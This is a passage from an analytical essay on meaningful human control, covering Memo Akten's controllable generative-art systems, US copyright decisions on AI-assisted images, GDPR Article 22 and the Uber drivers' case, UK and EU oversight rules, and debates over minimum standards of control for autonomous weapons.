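| Collaborative sketching | Draws together with a software agent | Uses an image classifier to guide the agent's drawing | Failed, because the agent's drawings looked like noise |
| Conducted text | Moves faders or waves their hands to blend styles of writing | Runs one network per style and mixes their predictions of how the text continues | Successful |
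| *Hello World* | Moves in front of a camera and adjusts how the network learns | Learns to reproduce the camera picture as it arrives | Successful |
| *Learning to See* | Arranges objects or draws under a camera | Redraws the camera picture as waves, flowers or other subjects | Successful |
| *Deep Meditations* | Edits a film out of sample images | Generates the images along a path through latent space | Successful, but not in real time |

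*Hello World* shows that the most capable method isn't always the easiest to control. Akten compared several methods for correcting a network's errors as it learns. The most stable one also learned fastest, but he never gained much control over the settings specific to it. The least stable method was the easiest to play. With a finger on each of two faders, he could bring the picture close to breaking up, make it break up and then recover it.

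### *Learning to See*

Akten published papers on *Learning to See* and *Deep Meditations* with Rebecca Fiebrink and Mick Grierson, his doctoral supervisors, before he finished the thesis. In *Learning to See*, a person puts everyday objects under a camera, and a screen redraws the arrangement as waves, fire, clouds, flowers or deep space. Dazed describes a version at the Barbican in London where a pencil, a fist or scrunched-up paper could become a wave or a galaxy.

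Akten trained a separate network for each subject on thousands of photographs. During training, software made a blurred grey copy of each photograph by shrinking it to a twenty-fourth of its width and height and enlarging it again, and randomly varied the copy's brightness and contrast. The network learned to restore the colour photograph from the copy. A network trained only on photographs of the sea will restore any blurred grey picture as if it showed the sea. If the picture shows a crumpled cloth, the network fills in water and foam but roughly preserves the arrangement of light and dark.

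This arrangement makes the system predictable. If the user moves a bright fold of the cloth to the left, the bright part of the image moves left too. The image updates about 15 times a second, so the user can see what each movement does. Because Akten trained all the networks the same way, someone who has learned to shape waves can apply most of that knowledge to fire.

The faders also control properties that people can name, such as brightness. They adjust the camera picture before it reaches the network, so the network generates different content. When Akten raised the brightness in the deep space version, the network replaced its distant galaxies with glowing nebulae instead of just lightening them.

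Akten was trying out objects from his desk, with no plan to make bouquets, when he noticed that the system turned the earpiece of a pair of headphones lying on a cloth into the centre of a flower, and the cloth around it into petals. He then crumpled the cloth to make it more petal-like and moved the earpieces until he liked the composition. His intent developed during the session, once he had learned enough about the system to carry it out. The composition was his own, as the third condition requires, although the network supplied the details of every petal.

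Akten gave up other capabilities for this control. Letting the network keep learning from the camera during use produced interesting results, but he switched this off because users could no longer tell which changes they had caused. He also kept using his original network after a newer one could produce larger images, because the newer one ran at only five images a second on his hardware.

### *Deep Meditations*

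A path through latent space produces a film, because each point along it produces an image. Akten writes that people were making such films by wandering at random from point to point, or by moving briefly between two points. He wanted to tell long stories, and eventually made an hour-long film. Its main network was trained on more than 100,000 photographs, including images of flowers, mountains, bacteria and galaxies.

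Nobody can edit lists of 512 numbers by eye, so Akten paired every list with the image it produces. A person cuts the images together in ordinary video editing software, and a program then makes the same cuts in the lists.

| Step | What the person does | What the software does | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Looks through about a thousand random images, deletes unwanted ones and duplicates rare ones | Generates the images | Predictability |
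| Short journeys | Watches what appears between pairs or trios of chosen images | Generates hundreds of short clips | Predictability |
| Edit | Puts chosen images on a timeline, in time with music if necessary | Repeats the edit on the lists of numbers | Intent |
| Filling the gaps | Chooses how precise and how smooth the movement should be | Plots a path and generates every frame | Intent |
| Final choice | Compares the film as 28 saved stages of the network's training would render it | Generates the chosen version in full resolution | Expression |

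The survey was necessary because the network produced far too many flowers and very few bacteria. The short journeys showed that a path from a mountain to a flower might pass through buildings, which someone who knew only its two ends would not have predicted. After watching the clip, the person could add another image in between to change the path.

Filling the gaps with straight lines may produce poor images. The network was trained using lists of 512 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost all such lists, treated as points in a 512-dimensional space, lie in a thin shell about √511 ≈ 22.6 units from the centre. In so many dimensions, two random points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so the midpoint of the line between them is only about 22.6/√2 ≈ 16 units out, where the network has had practically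 no training.

Following the curve of the shell avoids this problem, but the film then changes direction abruptly at each chosen image. Akten tried two ways to smooth the movement. In one, the software smooths the path and pushes it back onto the shell, so the film comes close to each chosen image at the right time. In the other, simulated springs pull a point along, and the film reaches every chosen image exactly but not quite on time. He usually preferred good timing, because points close to the chosen one produce very similar images.

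This is a good argument for Akten's comparison with creativity. One method gives more control over what appears and the other over when it appears, but neither gives more control overall. The better choice depends on whether the film has to match a piece of music.

### Judging control by making art

Akten writes that the qualities in his three conditions are very difficult to quantify systematically, and he conducted no user studies. He asked whether a method introduced any control where there had been none, and whether that control was continuous and real-time. He also asked whether he could use the method to make works that expressed his intent and personal style, and how the public and other artists responded.

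Anyone can check whether a picture responds when someone moves a fader, but it is harder for others to check whether the result carries Akten's intent. He was also judging software he had written himself. He knew this was a limitation and did not claim that his methods would work as well for other people. His own testing gives a reason to doubt that they would. While testing *Learning to See*, he often wanted a change that the faders could not make, and he could rearrange the filters in the code within seconds. A visitor to the Barbican could not do this, and so had less control over the same system.

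The public response is weak evidence of control. Akten reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia showed one of his videos in a keynote speech, but people can admire an image without knowing how much its maker controlled it. His observations of visitors are more relevant. Some left the installation after a few seconds, but others spent many minutes shaping a wave or arranging flowers, which would be less likely if their actions seemed to have no predictable effect. He also reports that two established artists, Scott Eaton and Patrick Tresset, successfully used similar methods in their own work.

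Part of what he wanted to know seems measurable. An experimenter could ask people to reproduce a target image with *Learning to See*, first with normal faders and then with faders whose functions kept changing. The difference in accuracy would indicate how much predictable faders helped them carry out an intention. The experiment would reveal little about personal style, or about discoveries like the headphone flowers, which began without a target.

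### The lower limit that remains

Akten's continuum still has a cut-off at the bottom. He says that a system too unpredictable for a person to come to understand does not allow MHC. The same applies to the incomprehensible faders, although they affect the image. If his three conditions are all necessary, a system that fails one of them offers no MHC, however well it meets the other two. Each condition is also a matter of degree, so there must be some point at which it counts as met. Akten writes of "sufficient predictability" but doesn't say how much is sufficient.

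Akten could reply that the cut-off is zero, so that any ability to foresee the result gives a user some control. This would fit his phrase "more or less (or no)", but it would make the conditions very easy to meet, since someone who guessed the effect of a fader slightly more often than chance would have some MHC. The heading "Necessary and sufficient conditions" may be stronger than he needs, and the text below it says only that the conditions form the basis of MHC.

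A system below Akten's limit merely fails to count as an example of MHC, whereas a weapon below the limit Article 36 wanted would be illegal. But Akten also applied a standard above zero when he judged his own work. He wrote that adding real-time control was not enough to meet the criteria he had set himself, and he kept refining each system until he felt it let him express his intent. He needed a standard as well as a continuum to decide when each prototype was good enough.

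Akten's stated aim was to maximise control, but he did not want absolute control over every pixel, which he says would remove the reason for using a neural network. He compares the relationship he wants to that of a film director with a skilled cinematographer, whose work may change the director's idea of the film. A director who dictated every detail would lose the cinematographer's contribution. The best amount of control for an artist may therefore be well below the maximum.

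### Which stage to count

Some artists control a network mainly through the images they train it on. Akten names Helena Sarin, Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler, who painstakingly select or create their own datasets, and says that people can immediately recognise their work. He concludes that these artists exercise very high levels of meaningful human control. Yet an artist could build such a dataset and then take random samples from the network, which Akten himself gives as an example of the "generate" button.

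He deals with this by limiting the thesis to control "at the algorithmic level", meaning control over how the network produces a particular output. A dataset shapes everything the network could produce but does not determine any single image. He had described a different spectrum in a 2018 interview with Artnome, based on who supplies the data and the algorithm. Artists who train their own or heavily modified algorithms on their own data were at one end, followed by those who train off-the-shelf algorithms on their own data, among whom he put Ridler and Sarin. That spectrum measures how much of the system an artist has made, while the thesis is about how well a person can steer a system as it produces something.

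Suppose one artist photographs ten thousand shells, trains a network on them and prints a hundred random samples. Another artist shapes one wave with a piece of cloth, using *Learning to See* and Akten's dataset of waves. The first artist has more control than the second over what the images have in common, but less over any particular image. Ranking the two artists by control would require deciding whether the series or the single image matters more.

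Roff and Moyes denied that control over a weapon at one stage can make up for its absence at another. In art it often can, because the artist can throw away a bad random sample before anyone else sees it. Careful work on the dataset and a good final selection may therefore be all the control an artist needs.

### From latent faders to written prompts

When he finished his thesis, Akten thought that research on controllable generators was growing rapidly, but that real-time control was still rare. The work he cites dates from 2016 to 2020, so it shows a wider interest in control but not the influence of his own account. Some of it addresses the problem of the smooth nebula. For example, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson inserted simple operations, such as rotation and enlargement, between the layers of a trained network. They could apply an operation to only some features of an image and produce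 results unlike anything in the training data.

Typing a description has since become a common way to ask for an image, a video clip or a song. A written prompt does better than a "generate" button on Akten's first condition because it conveys something about what the person wants, though how much depends on the medium and the prompt. Someone who asks for "a sad piano piece" has chosen the mood and the instrument but none of the notes, and someone who asks for a video of a dog on a beach has not said how the dog moves.

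Prompts meet the second condition less reliably. If changing one word also alters the background, the lighting and the dog, the prompt is much like a fader that changes several things at once. Practice can help, as it did with the cloth and headphones, but only if similar changes to the prompt have similar effects. A generator that lets the user keep most of the image and change one part should therefore give more MHC than one that starts again each time, even if both produce equally good pictures.

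Akten's director can also correct the cinematographer during a shot, whereas a person who must wait for a finished clip can only accept it or ask for another. If they ask for fifty clips and keep the best, they may get something close to what they wanted. By Akten's standard, most of that success comes from selection, and the fiftieth request gives them more control than the first only if they have learned from the earlier clips.

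## Legal tests of human contribution in copyright and automated decisions

In the United States, whether someone who asks an image generator for fifty pictures and keeps the best one owns the copyright in it depends on how much of the picture's expression they controlled. Data protection law has a similar test for decisions that software proposes, such as refusing someone a loan. Such a decision counts as more than automatic only if a human contributed enough to it. Neither test appears to come from the weapons debate. American copyright officials rely on cases about authorship that go back to the early days of photography, and European data protection law has its own rule on automated decisions.

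### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how American officials apply copyright law to AI. The law protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer could be an author despite using a machine, because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the scene. The Office considered whether people who prompt an AI make comparable choices.

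The US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. The Office compares a prompt to the instructions that a client gives an artist. An appeals court held that an organisation that commissioned a sculpture did not become an author by making detailed suggestions. But in another case, a man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps was the author, because the printer carried out his instructions mechanically. An image generator is more like the sculptor than the printer, since it supplies most of the detail.

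The Office tested this by asking an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture followed some of the instructions but left out others, such as the request for highly detailed wood. The generator also filled in details the prompt had left open, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added an incongruous human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

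The difference between the two pictures is weaker evidence than the gaps in the first one. Some generators let users fix the "seed", the number that starts the process, and produce nearly the same picture each time. A user who does this can predict the picture but has still determined very little of what is in it. They haven't chosen the cat's breed, for example. The Office accepts that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome", whereas Akten made predictability one of his three conditions. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and used his own body to place them.

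In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not make the user an author, because each attempt produces another random result and effort is not a basis for copyright. One commenter objected that a painter also reworks a canvas until it looks right. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared the user to someone who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one that fits, which does not make that person its author. The painter is the better comparison if each new prompt keeps the good parts of the picture and changes the rest. If each prompt starts a new picture, the gallery comparison fits better, and the user's position is much like that of the person at Akten's "generate" button.

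Other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author. The Office replied that even a detailed prompt does not control how current systems turn it into a picture, but that it might with better systems. The Office's conclusion therefore depends on how much control today's tools give, and could change without any change in the law.

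### Selection, arrangement and editing

People can get copyright in works they make partly with AI. Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with flowers by hand and had a generator turn the drawing into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work because the outline of the mask and the arrangement of stems and leaves remained visible. The registration covered only the human drawing that a viewer could still perceive, not the lighting or the three-dimensional nose and lips. Another applicant had software repaint his own photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused that application, partly because his photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

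By the same reasoning, someone who shapes a wave with crumpled cloth in Akten's *Learning to See* might have a copyright claim to the arrangement of light and dark, if it is original enough, but not to the foam the model adds.

A person can also select and arrange AI-generated material creatively. The Office registered a comic book whose author had written the text and arranged AI-generated pictures, but it protected only the text and the arrangement, not the individual pictures. The Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because choosing so few takes too little creativity. Keeping one picture out of fifty therefore does not make a compilation, but a person who edits a hundred random pictures into a sequence may have a claim to the sequence.

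Editing can also qualify. Some generators let users mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part. The Office says such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control where individual elements go. It decides case by case whether the edits are creative enough.

### Thirty-five edits and 624 prompts

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made a picture to find out how little human contribution would be enough for copyright. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes how he started with a prompt that asked for fractured glass, faces and "spaghetti noodle hair", chose one of the three images it produced, and enlarged the canvas. He then used inpainting, which regenerates a selected area and preserves the rest, more than 35 times in ten minutes to add a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

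The U.S. Copyright Office rejected "A Single Piece of American Cheese" in August 2024 but registered it on 30 January 2025. Invoke (2025) had claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves. According to Harvard Law School's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), copyright protects the picture as a "compilation".

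Jason Allen made many more attempts at his picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions into the generator Midjourney at least 624 times to reach the first version, according to IP Update's *Tragic Ending* (2023). In *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023), the Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register the picture, finding that it contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, which Allen would not exclude from his claim.

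| | "A Single Piece of American Cheese" | "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" |
|---|---|---|
| Main human work on the image | More than 35 edits to chosen areas | At least 624 prompts and revisions |
| Claim | The selection and arrangement of the parts | The picture, including AI-generated material |
| Result | Registered, January 2025 | Refused, September 2023 |

The results differ partly because Allen claimed more and partly because the Office treats a prompt for a whole picture differently from a prompt for part of one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) calls this distinction artificial and argues that any minimally creative selection or arrangement should qualify, whatever method the person used. However, inpainting let Keirsey decide where the third eye went and keep it there while he worked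 on the cheese, even though he did not draw the eye any more than Allen drew his figures. Keirsey's choices accumulated in the final picture, whereas a new prompt may discard what the previous one produced.

Patry thought Keirsey's changes were slight and that the Office changed its mind because Invoke could show the choices behind them. Invoke's software had stored every accepted edit as a separate layer. An artist who made the same edits without keeping a record would have had the same control over the picture but might not have been able to prove it.

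### Rulings in Washington and Beijing, and a case in Colorado

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register US copyright in a picture and listed his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*). In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright does not extend to works that an AI system creates entirely by itself (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling stands, but it does not establish how much human contribution is enough, because Thaler claimed none.

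Allen's lawsuit raises that question. He sued in Colorado federal court in September 2024 and asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He compares using Midjourney to using a camera. The Copyright Office replies that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of 10 June 2026.

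A Chinese court has accepted an argument like Allen's. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court considered a picture that a user had made with the generator Stable Diffusion by selecting more than 150 prompts and then making adjustments. The court found that the picture reflected his intellectual achievement and personal expression, so he was its author. The ruling is not a binding precedent in China.

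The Beijing court also started from the premise that only a human can be an author. It may have thought that prompting gives a person more control than American officials believe, or it may have required less control. In the notation used for weapons, the disagreement could be about *c* or about *m*, and the verdict alone does not show which. Japanese guidelines from 2024 treat the number of attempts as a relevant factor, whereas American officials consider effort irrelevant. A British law of 1988 provides copyright for computer-generated works with no human author and grants it to whoever made the necessary arrangements. It is unclear how that law applies to modern generators, but it shows that a legal system can protect a work without requiring a minimum of human authorship.

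### GDPR Article 22 and reviewers who change nothing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* notes that this right has limited exceptions.

The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid. A lender could pay someone to click "approve" on every refusal its software proposed, and then say that a human had taken part. The EU's data protection regulators rejected this argument in guidelines finalised in 2018, which say that human oversight must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 36 had reached a similar conclusion about a person pressing a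 weapon's "fire" button.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber. Four drivers had lost their accounts after the company suspected them of fraud, and they wanted to know how it had reached its decisions. If the decisions were solely automated, the GDPR entitled the drivers to meaningful information about the logic behind them. (Two years earlier, a lower court in Amsterdam had ordered Uber's rival Ola to explain an automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right.) Uber replied that its decisions had a human in the loop because employees on its Risk team reviewed them.

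The court rejected this defence and found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. The court also held that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold the relevant information.

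BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but found insufficient evidence of this for the third driver. So the court considered each driver's request separately, even within one company.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a procedure in which an employee must approve every deactivation is at level five, whatever the employee knows or does. Applying Article 22 requires examining what the employee knows and does. Suppose a reviewer at a lender confirms all 200 refusals that the software proposes in a day. The software may have been right every time, or the reviewer may have stopped checking because of automation bias. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, so a court would also have to know which documents the reviewer opened, how long each case took, and whether the lender would have accepted a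 different decision.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Under section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Reliance on profiling can vary by degree, but the assessor must still give a yes-or-no answer on whether the human involvement was meaningful.

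The section took full effect on 5 February 2026, and it also changed the consequences of that conclusion. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation may now make many significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive "special category" data, such as health information. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the change as one of the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

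A British lender whose reviewer merely clicks "approve" would fail the test for meaningful involvement. For an ordinary loan, the lender would then have to provide safeguards, whereas the general EU rule prohibits such a decision unless an exception applies. A government can therefore weaken a requirement for human involvement either by lowering the threshold or by reducing the consequences of falling below it.

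The same section contains a second, less demanding test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. If a reviewer had ten seconds to object and never did, the decision would probably not count as entirely automated under this test. The ordinary test would require examining what the reviewer contributed.

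The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could work like Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules for weapons, giving a known answer for each type of situation. They could make it harder for a company to present a rubber stamp as a review, but a minister could also use them to declare a weak form of review sufficient. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026.

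### Oversight that varies with risk under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

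A court applying Article 22 of the GDPR asks whether a person was meaningfully involved in a particular decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to plan oversight in advance for many decisions, with more oversight where the risk is greater. Like the "context-appropriate" wording in the UN drafts, it doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have or how well they should understand the software.

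Article 14 still depends on some fixed limits. The duty applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and not to those just outside that category. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match more easily than whether the oversight was "commensurate", although both people might simply have trusted the software.

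Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### From evidence of degree to a yes or no

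Copyright officials and judges consider evidence that comes in degrees, such as how much of a drawing is still visible or how thoroughly an employee reviewed a case, but they must decide yes or no whether to register a work or whether a decision was solely automated. None of the decisions described here sets a general minimum number of edits or minutes of review. Invoke wanted to find the "floor" for registration, but its success shows only that Keirsey's 35 or more edits were enough for that picture. Fewer edits might also have been enough, and a larger number of careless edits might not have been.

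Invoke and Uber both tried to prove that people had exercised control. Invoke had a layer for every edit, but the court had no examples or figures from the Risk team's conversations with drivers. A legal threshold therefore gives organisations a reason to record what people do, and perhaps to make their role look larger than it is. A log of clicks would prove that an employee took part in every decision, but not that they had considered any of them.

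Copyright officials can avoid an all-or-nothing verdict by protecting only part of a work. Kashtanova got protection for the drawing but not for the lighting, so the amount of human expression affected both whether the Office registered the image and how much of it was protected. A judge cannot easily divide the closure of a driver's account, because if the employee's review was only symbolic, the whole decision was automated.

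## Arguments for a cut-off and arguments for a scale

A court that has to decide for or against a driver needs a cut-off, even when the evidence varies by fine degrees, but that doesn't show that everyone who cares about human control needs one. A scale can include a cut-off, so the disagreement is about whether there should be a minimum level of control and whether setting one does more good than harm.

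### A prohibition that people can apply

The legal argument for a cut-off is that people must be able to work out from a prohibition whether they may use a particular weapon. They cannot do so from advice to keep more control rather than less, so a prohibition on weapons with too little human control must set a minimum level of control. Article 36 holds this view. In remarks that Crootof quotes, its director Thomas Nash told a CCW meeting in May 2014 that states should prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, as well as attacks carried out without it.

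The best reply is that the minimum can be vague, as other limits in international humanitarian law are. Crootof sees a wide grey area between a well-informed person who approves everything a weapon does and someone who merely presses a button when prompted. She thinks states can forbid the extremes now and adapt their interpretation of the rest.

This reply removes the need for a precise cut-off, but it still relies on a minimum level of human control that some weapons don't meet. To avoid setting any minimum, states would have to regulate something other than control, such as whether a weapon targets people.

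### Small reductions that add up

The decline of human control that Bode and Watts traced in air defence supports their call for a legal minimum. The argument runs:

- An army can reduce human control in many small steps.
- Each step may bring a benefit that seems to outweigh the small loss.
- If more control is merely better than less, no rule forbids any of the steps.
- Only a fixed minimum can therefore stop the army from removing nearly all the control.

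Suppose an operator has ten minutes to judge each target, and each software update cuts the current time by a tenth. No update removes more than a minute, but after 22 updates the operator has less than one minute per target.

One possible reply draws on Wood (2026), who observes that new technology has long been taking over soldiers' tasks "bit by bit". Stabilisers spared artillery crews much of the work of recalibrating their guns, and GPS spared bomber crews from finding targets with a map and compass. Few people would say that those crews lost control of their weapons. People can lose tasks without losing control, so it matters which tasks they lose. GPS replaced one way of finding a target, whereas the 22 updates take away the operator's chance to check whether the target is the right one.

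Someone who prefers a scale could also compare each update with the original system instead of the previous version, which would make the decline obvious. But stopping the decline would require deciding how far below the original is too far, which would mean setting a minimum.

### Whether delegating a killing is wrong in kind

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British Parliament, calls such people "agency-focused" and says they tend to argue that only humans can make moral decisions. Supporters of autonomy generally claim that it will lead to ethically better outcomes. The agency-focused objection can take this form:

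- Only someone who can understand moral reasons may decide to kill a person.
- A machine cannot understand moral reasons.
- If nobody can intervene after launch, the machine decides whom to kill.
- Killing people in this way is therefore wrong, however accurate the machine is.

Miller (2025), a philosopher, defends the claim about machines by arguing that programmers can give a weapon only non-moral substitutes for moral principles, such as an instruction to shoot at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. A soldier trying to surrender could still fit that description. Miller concludes that states should prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop, but that some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

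Miller nonetheless writes that "control is a matter of degree". A weapon that learns is less predictable, so people have less control over it, but he does not think this always makes it unacceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether it can learn during a mission, how much damage it can do, how far it can travel, how close civilians are and what is at stake in the war. He combines a scale of control with a prohibition on one type of arrangement.

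Wood replies that machines execute processes that people have set up and do not decide anything themselves. On this view, if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map and launches a weapon that does so, the soldier has made the decision and has not delegated it. Someone who sets a thermostat has likewise decided how warm the room should be.

The soldier made a decision about armoured vehicles in general, not about the one whose crew has just raised a white flag, even if Wood is right that "decide" is the wrong word for what a machine does. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen reports a similar objection from Eggert, another contributor to the same book. She says people might program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later selects individuals, and it may be unclear why it attacked one person rather than another.

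The dispute is therefore partly about how general a decision can be and still count as a human decision to kill, which is similar to Moyes's problem of how large a single attack can be. To turn the objection into a rule, its supporters would have to say when a decision becomes too general.

### Three systems and three dimensions

The main argument for a scale is that control consists of several things. A system can give people more control in one respect and less in another, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other, so no single cut-off can divide all systems into those with enough control and those without. Crootof lists five aspects of an attack over which people can have different degrees of control: why they chose the target, how they use force, who or what they harm, and when and where they do so. Akten relied on a similar view of creativity when he declined to set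 a threshold for generative art.

Roff and Moyes list several things that increase human control, including information, the chance to intervene in time, and predictability. Suppose an assessor scores three systems from 0 to 10 on each of these. The first is a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its crew know the surrounding sea well and can predict what it will fire at, but have only a couple of seconds to stop it. The second is a slow drone that searches for enemy vehicles. Its operator has several minutes to call off a strike, but the video is patchy and the software sometimes misidentifies objects. The third is a sentry robot that is mediocre on all three measures. The scores are invented.

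| | Ship's gun | Search drone | Sentry robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Time to intervene | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Predictability | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Total, equal weights | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Total, time counted twice | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Minimum of 4 on each | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Minimums of 6, 2 and 6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The gun ranks above the drone if the weights are equal and below it if time counts twice. If *w* is the weight on time and the other two weights are 1, the gun's lead is 3 − 5*w* + 4 = 7 − 5*w*, which falls to zero when *w* is 1.4. Whenever each of two systems beats the other on at least one dimension, either can rank higher, depending on the weights. Better measurement cannot settle which weights to use, because that is a judgement about what matters. Adding the scores also assumes that every step on a scale is the same size, which was already doubtful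 for the driving scores.

Setting a minimum score on each dimension removes the need for weights, because nobody has to decide how much extra information makes up for a lost minute. ICRAC took this approach in 2014 when it proposed three "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful human control. If the minimum is 4 on every dimension, the drone passes, and the gun fails only because its crew have so little time. But the sentry robot also passes, even though its total is 12 and the gun's is 20.

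Schraagen warns that conditions as strict as ICRAC's would rule out entire classes of precision-guided munitions and close-in defensive weapons, which might lead armies to use less precise weapons and kill more civilians.

The choice of minimums can matter as much as the choice of weights. With minimums of 6 for information, 2 for time and 6 for predictability, only the gun passes. A rule could instead require at least 2 on each dimension and a total of at least 15 with equal weights. The gun and the drone would then pass and the robot would fail, but the result would again depend on the weights. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule table suggests varying the minimums with the setting instead. A gun that fires only at missiles over open sea could need less time for intervention than a drone over a town.

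### Whether an exact line is arbitrary

If an operator with 120 seconds to judge a target has enough control, an operator with 119 seconds surely does too. With a cut-off at exactly 120 seconds, only the first would count as having enough, although the two don't differ in any important way. Any other exact figure would have the same fault, so it seems no exact cut-off can be justified.

Schraagen comes close to this argument when he denies that there are "hard and clear-cut distinctions" between weapons in how autonomous they are. A guided missile and a loitering munition both search for targets that match parameters people have set. The missile's parameters are narrower, but he does not think this puts the two weapons in different categories.

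However, some cut-offs are better than others even when the boundary is uncertain. Suppose trials show that most operators need about 90 seconds to check a target against a map and look for civilians nearby. A cut-off of 100 or 120 seconds would be reasonable, but ten seconds would be too short. Choosing 120 over 100 may be arbitrary, but people accept somewhat arbitrary speed limits because they are better than none.

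If where to draw the line is a political choice, as Roff and Moyes hold, that is a reason to be careful about who makes it, but it does not mean that nobody should make it.

### Designing down to the minimum

Once a system meets a legal minimum for human control, giving people more control may cost its maker money or make the system slower, with no further legal benefit. If makers respond to these incentives, some will provide less control than they would have without the minimum. This is a familiar worry about minimum standards, though none of the writers discussed here makes it a main objection to meaningful human control. The worry fits Akten's approach best, since he tried to maximise control and would have had little use for a minimum.

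Suppose ten companies make targeting software. Five give the operator one minute per target and the other five give five minutes, so the average is three. A new law then requires at least two minutes. The first five companies raise their time to two minutes and, at worst, the others all cut theirs to the same. The average falls by a minute, but if a proper check takes 90 seconds, operators at all ten companies can now complete one, up from five companies before the law. Whether the law has improved human control depends on whether the average time or the shortest time matters more.

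A law can set a minimum and also impose a duty to do better. IHL prohibits attacks on civilians, and it also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so an army with better information may have to do more. Calvert, whose principles cover automated driving among other things, similarly asks designers to keep improving systems already in use. A duty to improve is harder to enforce than a minimum, though, so companies might still concentrate on the minimum.

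### Degrees of responsibility

Another argument for a scale is based on responsibility. People want human control so that someone is responsible for what a machine does. Responsibility seems to come in degrees, since one person can deserve more blame than another for the same accident. Responsibility depends on control, so control should come in degrees too.

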